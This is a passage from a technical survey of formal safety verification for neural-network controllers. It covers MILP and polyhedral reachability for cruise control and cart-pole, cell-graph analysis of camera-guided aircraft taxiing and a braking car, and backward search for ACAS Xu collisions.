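To find the limits after a step, the tool solves an optimisation problem for each direction. For the cart, it maximises p' + 2v' over all current states in the polyhedron, subject to p' = p + v, v' = v − 0.5z and z = ReLU(v). Everything here is linear except the last equation. The big-M encoding replaces it with linear inequalities, using a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

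0 ≤ z − v ≤ M · b, and 0 ≤ z ≤ M · (1 − b).

If b is 0, the first line forces z = v, and the second then requires v to be at least 0. If b is 1, the second line forces z = 0, and the first then requires v to be at most 0. These are the neuron's two cases. An optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables is called a mixed-integer linear program, and standard solvers can find its true maximum. Because the network and the plant are in the same problem, each state stays linked to the network's output for that state within the step.

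M must exceed every value that a neuron can take. With M = 0.3, a cart with speed 0.4 can't satisfy the inequalities for either value of b, so the solver leaves it out without warning and the proof becomes unsound. In his thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Bacci writes that M can come from known limits on the states or be found empirically. An M found empirically is a weaker basis for a proof.

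Each network in the experiments has one output neuron for each of a few actions and chooses the action with the highest score. The tool handles each action separately, adding the constraint that its score is at least as high as the others. It also separates cases where the plant follows different rules, such as a ball in the air and a ball on the ground. One polyhedron can therefore have several successors, and each Xₖ is a union of polyhedra. For cruise control, two actions and eight directions give up to 16 optimisation problems per polyhedron and step, each of which must encode 128 neurons.

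The pole's acceleration depends on its angle through nonlinear equations, which a linear program cannot contain, so the tool draws a box around the variables involved, cuts it into cells, and uses interval arithmetic to compute a range of outputs for each cell. Additional 0-or-1 variables select a cell, and the solver may then pair any input in the cell with any output in its range. For example, if y = x² and x is between 0 and 1, the solver can pair x = 0.5 with a y as large as 1 when there are two equal cells, but no larger than 0.36 when there are ten. Smaller cells give tighter results but larger optimisation problems.

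### Three templates for cruise control

In the cruise-control problem of Bacci and colleagues, the car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Ten times a second, the network receives the gap between the cars and the speed of its own car, then accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s². A gap of zero or less is a crash. The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each car.

They first trained a network to keep a 10-metre gap and analysed it with three templates, for starting gaps of 20 to 40 metres.

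With rectangles, the analysis reached a gap of zero, although the network is safe. A rectangle limits each car's position separately. Suppose that the reachable states at some step include one with the front car at 150 metres and the follower at 140, and another with the front car at 160 metres and the follower at 152. The gaps are 10 and 8 metres, but a rectangle containing both states also contains one with the front car at 150 metres and the follower at 152, which is a crash.

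Octagons also limit the difference between the two positions, so this analysis found no crash. However, it never ended, because the octagon still limits the front car's absolute position. That car moves 2.8 metres with every step, so each new set contains positions that no earlier set covers.

The third template has eight directions, which give upper and lower limits on the follower's acceleration, the front car's speed, the difference in speed, and the gap. It leaves out the cars' positions on the road. With this template, all further steps stayed inside the sets already found, and those sets contained no crash states.

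Each of these eight directions is also an octagon direction, so the octagon analysis included all the information the proof needed. It also tracked absolute positions, which prevented it from finishing. Someone had to notice that these could be left out, because greater precision would not have helped.

### What the experiments proved

Bacci and colleagues trained several agents (networks that choose actions) for each problem with reinforcement learning, and gave the tool 300 seconds for each. The averages below cover only the successful proofs:

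| Loop | Template | Agents proved safe | Average closing step | Average number of polyhedra | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
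| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

Training runs for the ball and the cars ended after at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of simulated time. The proofs show that the successful agents stay safe long after that.

The ball starts between 7 and 10 metres above the ground and loses a tenth of its speed at each bounce. The agent must keep it bouncing, and can either hit it downwards, which adds 4 metres per second, or do nothing. Bacci's thesis treats this task as a safety property rather than a liveness property by defining a ball at rest on the ground as the unsafe state. The system has only two state variables, so even rectangles enclosed the reachable states tightly enough.

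For the cart-pole, rectangles and octagons over all four variables failed on every agent. The custom template is an octagon over the pole's angle and angular speed, leaving out the cart's position and speed. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright. Bacci and colleagues removed the usual limits on the cart's position, so the proofs do not bound how far the cart can move.

In the cart-pole proofs, the agents can observe the cart's position and speed, and the template leaves both unlimited. If a network uses either of them, its neurons can take arbitrarily large values, and no finite M is large enough. The proofs then hold only while the cart stays within the range that M allows, which they don't guarantee. Bacci and colleagues state that M does not restrict the system's states, but they don't discuss this case.

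Shorter time steps made the cart-pole easier to verify: the containment test succeeded after 27 steps on average, instead of 100. For bounded methods, shorter steps usually make verification harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that a higher control frequency requires more steps to cover the same period, until current techniques fail. A containment test avoids this problem because it has no fixed period to cover, though six agents are not much evidence for a general rule.

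Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler method that analyses the network alone. It computes the ranges of gap and speed for which the network may choose each action, then replaces the network with these ranges. It failed for every agent, either because it ran out of time or because it found a possible violation that it could not confirm or rule out. This is probably because separate ranges do not record which gaps occur with which speeds. Suppose a network accelerates at a gap of 10 metres and a speed of 27 metres per second, and also at a gap of 60 metres and a speed of 33. The ranges then also allow it to accelerate at a gap of 10 metres and a speed of 33, where the real network brakes.

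### Agents without a proof

Twenty-four attempts in the table ended without a proof. In some of them the agent may really crash. In others the template may have been too coarse, or too fine to close, or the 300 seconds may have been too short. Bacci and colleagues do not say how many attempts each cause explains.

A safe agent can fail the test. They mention that an agent that always brakes is trivially safe. Their equations don't stop the car at zero speed, so it brakes to a standstill and then reverses faster and faster. The difference in speed grows by 0.1 metres per second at every step. Since the custom template has an upper limit on this difference, no new set ever fits inside the earlier ones, and the tool runs until it times out. If the template had only lower limits on the gap and on the difference in speed, a new set would fit inside the earlier ones as soon as the gap started to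 grow.

This matters most for the experiment with sensor errors, in which each reading of the gap or speed may be off by up to 0.05 (metres, or metres per second). The number of agents proved safe fell from 20 to 5. Nobody exhibited a crash for the other 15, so they may still be safe, although Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the agents "remain safe". Sensor errors enlarge the sets at every step, which makes both checks harder to pass even for a safe agent. A bounded search for a real crash could settle some of these cases. The average run time was shorter with sensor errors, but it includes only the agents that the tool finished with, so it doesn't show that the problem was easier.

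The 20 proofs with exact sensors also conflict with the start region printed for this experiment. In that region, the gap is between 30 and 50 metres and the follower drives at 36 metres per second, 8 faster than the front car. Braking at 1 m/s², the follower needs 8 seconds to match speeds and closes the gap by 32 metres in that time. Every agent crashes from a gap of 30 metres, so a sound method could not have proved any of them safe. Bacci's thesis gives the same region. The runs most likely used different numbers from the printed ones, but an error in the tool would also explain the discrepancy. How far the count of 20 can be trusted depends on which explanation is right.

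The 22 agents were also a selected group, so 20 of 22 is not the share of all trained agents that are safe. With the reward that counted only survival, the tool attempted a proof only after an agent reached an average test score of 1,000, which means surviving every test run to the end. Because that reward gave no credit for staying close to the front car, some of the safe agents may have dropped far behind.

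### What later methods changed

A person has to design the template, but one template then works for many agents. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) choose the directions automatically at each step, using the network's weight matrices and the shape of its activation functions, to fit the true reachable set of a linear plant closely. A close fit was the obstacle to closure in the cruise-control example, so their method addresses precision more than closure.

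Another limitation is that the models advance time in steps. The ball in the 2021 model bounces only at the step after it has reached or passed the ground. A ball falling from 10 metres arrives at about 14 metres per second and covers 1.4 metres in one step, so the model can place it more than a metre underground before it bounces. The effect is tiny for the cars, because the true gap between them differs from a straight line by only about a millimetre between two steps.

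Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, treat time as continuous. They take a candidate box and check each face, rather than computing reachable sets forward until no new states appear. If the state never moves outwards anywhere on the faces, even under the worst disturbance, no trace that starts in the box can leave it. Open-loop verifiers provide the linear bounds on the network that this check uses.

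In a continuous version of the braking cart, the position p changes at rate v and the speed v at rate −v/2. Boxes aren't always enough here, because a cart that is still rolling at the right-hand face of any box moves out of it. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore also allow a linear change of variables, which slants the boxes. If p + 2v is one of the variables, its rate of change is v − v = 0, so no trace crosses a face where p + 2v is constant. They demonstrated the method on a leader and follower with eight state variables. The method assumes that the network acts continuously, whereas real controllers usually hold each command until the next step.

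*Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) also covers unlimited continuous time, for linear plants and safe regions with holes for obstacles. Its method requires the whole safe region to be invariant, and the braking cart doesn't meet this condition even though it is safe.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), applies a containment test to controllers that run at fixed intervals. The calculation stops when all states after one step lie among those after the previous step. It also encloses every state that the plant passes through between two commands. The controllers are Boolean circuits instead of ReLU networks. They divide the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and apply one fixed action in each, so the analysis does not need to bound the outputs of neurons.

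When the proof fails, Kresse and colleagues' program tries to repair the controller. It searches for a different action in the cell where the failure occurred. If none helps, it goes back a step and tries again, because a car may already be moving too fast to stop several steps before a crash. It then changes the circuit only in the affected cells and resumes the proof. Kresse and colleagues report successful repairs for cruise control, docking and a car moving in the plane.

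*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), like *Closing the Loop*, stops after 50 steps of the ARCH version of cruise control. Their network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons, while the 2021 agents had two layers of 32 or 64. The total number of neurons is similar, but the 2021 experiments leave open how well the method copes with deeper networks. They also assume a front car that never brakes. (*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reaches unlimited time for neural car control by program logic instead.)

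### Randomised policies

All the agents so far choose the action with the highest score. A randomised policy turns the scores into probabilities and samples an action according to them. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) extend the polyhedra and mixed-integer programs to such policies. They prove an upper bound on the probability that the loop reaches a bad state within k steps.

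An invariant is of little use here. The usual formula, called softmax, makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score, so no action ever has zero probability. A cruise controller could then by chance accelerate at every step, so any set of states that no possible step can leave would have to include a crash. Small risks also accumulate, and a 0.1% risk at each step becomes a risk of about 63% over 1,000 steps. Bacci's thesis gives a similar reason for the time limit in his work on faulty actuators, which also aims to bound a probability.

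For each polyhedron, the tool finds the highest and lowest score of every action and converts them into a range of probabilities. For example, if one of two actions has a score between 1 and 2 and the other between 0 and 1, the first action's probability is between 50% and e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If this range is wider than a chosen threshold, such as 33 percentage points, the tool cuts the polyhedron in two. It samples 1,000 states and picks the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite graph whose transitions have probability ranges. A solver then computes the worst-case risk over all these ranges, so the true risk cannot exceed this bound.

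The horizons are short. With a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker typically reached 20 steps for the bouncing ball, 7 for cruise control and 6 for an inverted pendulum. Their lowest bounds were 0 for the ball, 3.1% for cruise control and 5.7% for the pendulum.

They also used containment, but only to reduce computation. When an earlier polyhedron contained a new one, they merged the new one into it. For cruise control with octagons, merging reduced the run time from 152 to 60 minutes and raised the bound from 3.1% to 7.8%. With custom templates, whose directions followed the policy's decision boundaries, the bound rose from 3.8% to 47%.

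In the cruise-control runs, the cars could start 3 metres apart with the follower driving 4 metres per second faster than the lead car. The follower needs 8 metres to match speeds, so it crashes after about 0.84 seconds even if it brakes the whole time. If the time step was 0.1 seconds, as in 2021, the 3.1% bound covers the first 0.7 seconds, and a drive from this start is certain to crash within the next two steps.

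## Camera-guided aircraft taxiing: a finite graph of state cells

With polyhedra, the search for a closed set of states can run forever, because each step can produce a slightly different polyhedron. The search must end if the analysis first divides the state space into finitely many cells, usually boxes of equal size, and expands every set it computes to whole cells. Several teams have tried this on an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera on its wing.

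### From a loop to a graph

The program treats each cell in the same way:

1. An open-loop verifier bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in the cell.
2. The plant's equations turn the cell and this range of commands into a box that contains every possible next state.
3. The program draws an edge from the cell to every cell that the box overlaps.

States beyond the grid count as one more cell, which a cautious analysis treats as bad.

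The finite graph covers all of the loop's infinitely many traces. Every state of a trace lies in some cell. Whenever the loop moves from one state to the next, the graph has an edge between their cells, because the box in step 2 contains every possible successor. Each trace, finite or infinite, therefore follows a path in the graph, and a trace to a bad state would follow a path to a bad cell. If such a path exists, removing its cycles gives one that visits no cell twice. In a graph of 16,384 cells, that path has at most 16,383 steps.

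Forward search starts with the initial cells and repeatedly adds their successors. The graph is finite and no cell is ever removed, so the set eventually stops growing. No edge then leads out of the set, which makes it an inductive invariant. If it contains no bad cell, the loop is safe for unlimited time. Backward search starts with the bad cells and marks every cell that has an edge into a marked one, until no more can be marked. The loop stays safe forever from any unmarked cell. One backward search gives a result for every cell in the grid, whereas a forward search covers only one initial set.

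A marked cell may still be safe, because rounding creates paths that no real trace follows. The braking cart, which halves its speed at every step, causes a false alarm however fine the grid is. The slowest row of cells covers speeds from 0 to w. A cart at the front of one of these cells with speed w moves into a cell further forward, and its speed drops to w/2. This speed is in the same row, so the next edge again includes the case of a cart at the front of its cell with speed w. In the graph, the cart can repeat this step until it passes position 1.

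### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, analysed a network that guides a Cessna 208B at 5 metres per second. The state consists of the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's direction and that line. With speed v = 5 m/s and a distance L = 5 m between the front and back wheels, the plant equations are

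p' = p + v · Δt · sin θ, and θ' = θ + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ,

where φ is the steering angle. The network estimates p and θ from a camera image, and a fixed law turns the estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74 · (estimated p) − 0.44 · (estimated θ).

An aircraft 10 metres off the centre line and parallel to it steers back at 7.4 degrees. The network gives a new command every second, and between commands the plant equations advance in 0.05-second steps.

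The network's input is a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. A grid over all possible images is infeasible, since splitting each pixel's brightness into just two ranges gives 2^128 cells, about 3 × 10^38. Almost all the images it covered would also look nothing like a runway, and nobody has a formula describing the ones that do.

Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator produces an image from a state and two extra numbers called latents. A second network learns to distinguish generated images from training images, while the generator learns to produce images that the second network can't distinguish. The latents are meant to capture what varies between images with the same p and θ, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. Most verifiers could not handle the generator, so the team trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate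 it.

They then joined the generator to the controller. The combined network takes four numbers (p, θ and the two latents) and returns the estimates of p and θ. For each cell, a verifier computes, to within 0.0001, the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all values of the latents.

The grid has 128 by 128 cells. It covers distances up to 11 metres on either side and heading errors up to 30 degrees, so each cell is about 17 centimetres by 0.47 degrees. Katz and colleagues checked two properties:

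- The aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line.
- The aircraft moves towards the centre.

For the first property, backward search showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointed outwards, so it probably has no time to turn.

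For the second, the team started with all states within 10 metres and 10 degrees and computed which cells the aircraft could be in at each step. This set shrank to a small region around the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds. Once two successive sets are the same, all later ones are too, because the graph's edges don't change over time. Reaching this region within 16 seconds is a safety property because it has a deadline, and the proof also shows that the aircraft then stays near the centre line.

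### Why faster control is harder to prove

A controller that corrects its course more often usually steers better. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak varied the frequency on the same grid and recorded the share of cells from which they could show that the aircraft stays on the runway:

| Control frequency | Cells shown safe |
|---|---|
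| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with wider error bounds | 83% |

At 100 Hz, each step is so short that the aircraft hardly moves within a cell, and the rounding to whole cells is larger than the movement, but the aircraft itself does not become dangerous.

A rough calculation shows why no cell passes. Suppose that the network estimates the state perfectly. On the runway part of the grid, the steering law turns the aircraft by at most about 0.2 degrees in a hundredth of a second, and a cell spans 0.47 degrees. Every cell therefore has an edge that leaves the heading range unchanged. If the aircraft points even slightly outwards, there is also an edge to the next position cell with the same heading range. A path along these edges takes the aircraft from the centre line across 58 cells in 58 steps, so it leaves the runway after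 0.6 seconds. This would require a sideways speed of 17 metres per second, but the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second.

At 10 Hz, the steering turns an aircraft near the runway's edge by about 0.7 degrees per step, which is more than the heading width of a cell. In the graph, the aircraft can no longer stay in the same heading range from one step to the next, so the false path stops before it leaves the runway.

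### Continuous control through local linear models

With continuous control, the steering angle follows the image at every instant, so there is no control step to use as an edge. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues choose the duration of an edge themselves and replace the network, near each cell, with a linear formula plus an error. They proceed as follows:

1. Simulate runs from random points in the cell for the chosen duration, draw a box around their start and end points, and enlarge it somewhat.
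2. Fit a linear formula for the steering angle to the network's outputs in this box.
3. Record how far the network's output lies above and below the formula, and add this range to the formula as an error.
4. Let CORA, the reachability tool from the ARCH competition, enclose all states that the aircraft can pass through when it steers by the formula with any error in the range.
5. If the enclosure leaves the box, enlarge the box and start again from the simulation.
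6. Draw edges to all cells that the aircraft may be in at the end.

The aircraft can react at every instant during such an edge, but the analysis rounds to whole cells only once, at the end. This is why continuous control does far better in the table than control at 100 Hz.

Step 3 needs a proof, because any error outside the recorded range would invalidate the edges. An open-loop verifier has to check whether the network's output stays between two linear functions of its input throughout the box. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but for around 80% of the cells, the tools neither proved nor refuted the bounds. Most runs of α,β-CROWN hit the time limit, even after the team raised it to 12 hours, and nnenum mostly stopped with exceptions.

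Among the cells that the tools settled, most bounds held, and a few failed by around 5%. The team then widened all bounds by 10% and repeated the analysis, which gave the 83% in the last row. The wider bounds are more plausible, but for most cells the tools had not proved them either. The figures for fixed frequencies depend on the same bounds, since the team used the recorded errors there too. All the percentages in the table therefore depend on mostly unproved bounds, whereas Katz and colleagues originally used a verifier to compute the steering range of every cell.

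The queries became a benchmark in the yearly competition for open-loop verifiers. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report proofs of the listed queries, mostly in about 3 to 30 seconds, in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists one query as violated and the others as proved. By the latest round, the fastest tools mostly needed about two seconds or less, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

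So the queries now look feasible. But a benchmark's time limits may total at most six hours, or 1.3 seconds for each of the 16,384 cells, and the competition uses only a sample of the cells. Its results don't establish the bounds for the whole grid, and the violated query shows that the bounds can't be assumed without checking.

### Composition and unrolling

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, address the false paths directly. They distinguish error within one control step from error that builds up through repeated rounding.

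Katz and colleagues introduce the first error, a common one with intervals, by combining the cell's range of steering angles with its range of headings as if the two were independent. With perfect estimates and small angles, the heading one second later is 0.56 · θ − 0.74 · p. This varies by about 0.39 degrees over one cell, but treating heading and steering as independent gives about 0.80 degrees.

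Composition removes this error by analysing the generator, the controller and the plant as one function from state to next state. Cai and colleagues first added the plant equations to the network as a final layer. This failed because α,β-CROWN's initial bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they went past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They then used nnenum to compute the exact set of network outputs, keeping track of which inputs produced each output, and approximated the sine and tangent by linear formulas with an error term.

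Unrolling reduces the second error. It chains several control steps into one larger network and rounds to whole cells only after the last of them. (The program still has to compute the shorter stretches, so that it does not miss a bad state in between.) For the taxiing aircraft, the three methods compare as follows:

| | Separate ranges | Composition, 1 step | Composition, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
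| Cells reachable from one cell after 2 steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final set around the centre line | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Time until the set stops changing | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |

The final set from separate ranges is 175% larger than the one from two unrolled steps. On the standard grid, all three methods can show that the aircraft stays on the runway. When Cai and colleagues doubled both dimensions of the cells, with the aircraft starting within 9 metres of the centre line, only the two-step method could show this.

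### A car that creeps through the grid

The second loop controls a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle ahead. A network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images and gives 20 commands a second. The grid divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 100 by 100 cells. In simulations, 3,463 cells contained a state from which the car crashed.

With one step per edge, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even for a nearly stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle. The slowest cells contain speeds up to 0.3 metres per second, at which the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, while a cell is 60 centimetres long. As with the braking cart, the car is slower after one step but still in the slowest row, so the graph contains a path that leads cell by cell into the obstacle.

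They also tried lower control frequencies, and together the runs give a clear picture when sorted by the time that passes before each rounding:

| Time per edge | Control frequency and unrolling | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz, 1 step | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz, 2 steps | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz, 1 step | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz, 3 steps | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz, 2 steps | 2,892 |
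| 0.20 s | 5 Hz, 1 step | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz, 3 steps | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz, 2 steps | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz, 3 steps | 6,035 |

It makes almost no difference whether the longer edge comes from unrolling or from slower control. Slower control is slightly less safe. Compared with 20 Hz, the number of cells with a simulated crash rises by 1.7% at 10 Hz and by 4.4% at 5 Hz. But the share of cells without a verdict falls from 38.7% at 20 Hz to 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz. Choosing the frequency with the most provable cells would therefore mean choosing the worst of the three controllers.

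CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound tool, settled fewer than a third of the 3,868 undecided cells at 20 Hz. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settles them all, finding that one contains a crash and the other 3,867 are safe. Its procedure uses the cells only as starting sets, then combines splitting with forward and backward calculation, as CLIPPER and FABRIC do, and never rounds back to the grid. The backward calculation decided 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells.

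This took 1,043 GPU-hours. Without a graph, the proof covers only a fixed horizon. A long enough horizon covers a whole braking run, because the model car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second even with no braking command, and so stops within 12 seconds. An aircraft has to stay near the centre line for as long as it taxis, so its safety proof needs the graph or some other invariant.

### How the number of cells grows

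Both loops have only two state variables. With 128 ranges per variable, a third variable would raise the number of cells from 16,384 to 2.1 million, and a fourth would raise it to 268 million. Latents do not increase the number of cells, because every edge allows for all their values. However, they make each network query harder, and unrolling adds a new set of latents for every step.

Cai and colleagues report that, for taxiing, the one-step method took 51 machine-hours for the whole grid, or about 11 seconds per cell, and the two-step method took 3,955 hours, or about 14 minutes per cell. At the same time per cell, a grid over four state variables would take some 96 machine-years with the one-step method and over 7,000 with the two-step method. Many machines can share the work, since each cell's edges can be computed independently, and a forward search needs edges only for the cells it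 reaches. Rounding the controller's inputs to a grid also helps, because one run of the network then gives the output for a whole cell. Even with these measures, computing time still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Generated images and real ones

All these proofs cover only images that a generator can produce. They also hold for a real aircraft if, in every state, each image from the real camera makes the network steer within the range computed for the generated images. Nobody has proved this for either loop.

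For each of the 10,000 training images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance to the nearest image that the generator can make, where a distance of 1 corresponds to turning a single pixel from white to black. They also ran simulations from nine starting positions with both kinds of images, and the paths looked similar. This is useful evidence, but a small change in an image can greatly change a neural network's output, so a small distance does not guarantee a similar steering angle. A proof that covered every image within a given distance of a generated one would also cover the training images within that distance. Katz and colleagues list combining generated variation with pixel noise as future work.

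The training images come from a flight simulator and show only 200 metres of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to later work. They trained the generator with latents between −1 and 1, then found from their first verification results that it often made flawed images near the ends of this range. They cut the range to ±0.8, which hardly affected the measured distances. Removing unrealistic images is reasonable, but it also makes the property easier to prove, and the limit of 0.8 can't be checked against any physical quantity.

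Akinwande and colleagues replace the GAN with a stochastic world model, in which each latent stands for a physical quantity, such as the lighting. A proof then covers a stated range of conditions, which someone could in principle compare with measurements on site. For taxiing, their smallest model has 50,000 parameters and reproduces unseen simulator images better than the original GAN, which has 2.76 million. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a simpler model with one image per state, so it has no variation in conditions to cover.

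For braking, the difference is larger. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the grey images from the GAN score 0.449 and those from a world model 0.713. The procedure has reached a verdict on all 10,000 cells for the GAN, which gets the average brightness right but loses the structure of the scene. For a world model that produces colour images and scores 0.823, it has so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found a crash in 3,498. Almost all of the remaining 1,825 have yet to be analysed. That run also uses a simpler distance-estimation network than the published benchmark does. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their models only on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects the models to a real camera.

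## Horizontal aircraft collision avoidance: searching backwards from a collision

The two camera-guided loops each had two state variables, but an encounter between two aircraft needs at least five: two for the intruder's relative position, one for the angle between the headings, and one for each speed. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to verify a collision avoidance loop over its whole operating range. Even at their coarsest setting, a grid over that range would have about 1.5 billion cells for each previous command. They avoided building a graph of all these cells by searching backwards from the collisions, following only states that can lead to one.

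### From one large table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is a system that helps an unmanned aircraft (the ownship) avoid colliding with another aircraft (the intruder). Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or right (3 degrees per second). Its designers computed a score for every advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table. The table's inputs are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, both speeds, the previous advisory, and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

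Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a table already 180 times smaller than the original. It still had 120 million grid points with five scores each and took up over 2 GB, but it would have to be under about 120 MB to fit on older certified hardware. A neural network trained to reproduce the scores took up 2.4 MB but ran 50 times slower than a table lookup. They therefore trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ. Only one runs at each step, which made the system slightly faster than the table lookup.

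In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0147% with the table and 0.0145% with the networks. A near mid-air collision, called a collision from here on, means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.

### Why the networks became a standard test

*Reluplex* (2017) made the prototype a popular test case by using its networks to evaluate an exact solver for questions about ReLU networks. With six layers of 50 neurons, the networks were small, but still much larger than earlier exact methods could handle. They also came with requirements that make sense to a pilot, such as that the network must command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Competitions still test verification tools on these networks. In the results of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition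 (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the fastest tool typically needed one to three seconds per query.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such requirements "only sanity checks". A network can command a turn too late. One second later, the previous advisory has changed, so the system uses a different network, which may command a turn the other way. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the system commands a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the aircraft keeps turning right until the collision.

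### One step backwards

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors make no errors. Any failure under these assumptions therefore can't be caused by bad weather or a slow pilot.

They also changed the controller. Before a network runs, the program rounds the relative position, headings and speeds to a grid, and the network receives only one representative point for each grid box. A given network therefore gives the same advisory everywhere in a box. The aircraft's actual states are not rounded.

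Bak and Tran never run the network backwards, which was the hard part of FABRIC's search. They assume an advisory, run the aircraft backwards under it, and then run the network forwards to check the assumption:

1. Take a set of states and the advisory *a* that the ownship followed during the last second. Compute all states from which the aircraft would have arrived in this set under *a*.
2. List the grid boxes that these predecessors touch.
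3. For each of the five advisories *b* that could have come before *a*, run the corresponding network once per box. Keep the boxes where it outputs *a*.
4. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart everywhere in a kept box, stop and report a chain from a valid initial state to a collision. The system is inactive beyond that distance.
5. Otherwise, cut the predecessors down to the kept boxes and repeat from step 1, with *b* in place of *a*.

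If step 3 keeps no boxes for any *b*, that branch of the search ends.

For example, suppose two aircraft are nose to nose, 400 feet apart and closing at 1,200 feet per second, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". One second earlier they were 1,600 feet apart. If all five networks command a turn at that distance, none of them can have issued that advisory, so the branch ends after one step.

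Step 1 loses no precision. At a fixed turn rate, the ownship's velocity rotates, so one second of flight is a linear function of the positions and velocity components. This function has an exact inverse. The program stores sets as polytopes (polyhedra in any number of dimensions), and a linear function turns a polytope into another polytope. The program cuts polytopes at the grid boundaries but never expands a piece to fill its box, which avoids the false paths of the cell graphs.

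### Why an exhausted search covers unlimited time

Suppose the search covers all collision states and every branch ends without reaching an initial state. If a trace led from an initial state to a collision, its last state would be in one of the starting sets. The state before it would be among the predecessors, and step 3 would keep it because the network gave that advisory there. The same holds for each earlier state, so the search would have followed the trace back to its initial state and reported it. Therefore, no trace of any length leads to a collision. The search takes as many backward steps as it needs to end every branch, with no limit set beforehand.

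In theory, a chain could go back forever without leaving the system's range. The search would then never finish, so it would not produce a false proof. Bak and Tran did not observe such a chain.

A chain that reaches an initial state is a real trace of the rounded loop, since each step backwards is exact and running the network has confirmed every advisory. Only the starting sets are slightly too large, because squares can't fit a circle exactly. For example, the outer corners of four 500-foot squares around the intruder are 707 feet from it. A chain can therefore end in a miss, which simulating the flight would reveal.

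### Collisions within a minute

The first attempt covered ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. The grid was 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. This gives 4 squares, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds and 240 headings. Each combination has five possible last advisories and two vertical cases. In one case the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout, and in the other τ counts down and reaches zero at the moment of the collision. The program searches each of the resulting 4 · 11 · 12 · 240 · 5 · 2 = 1,267,200 partitions separately.

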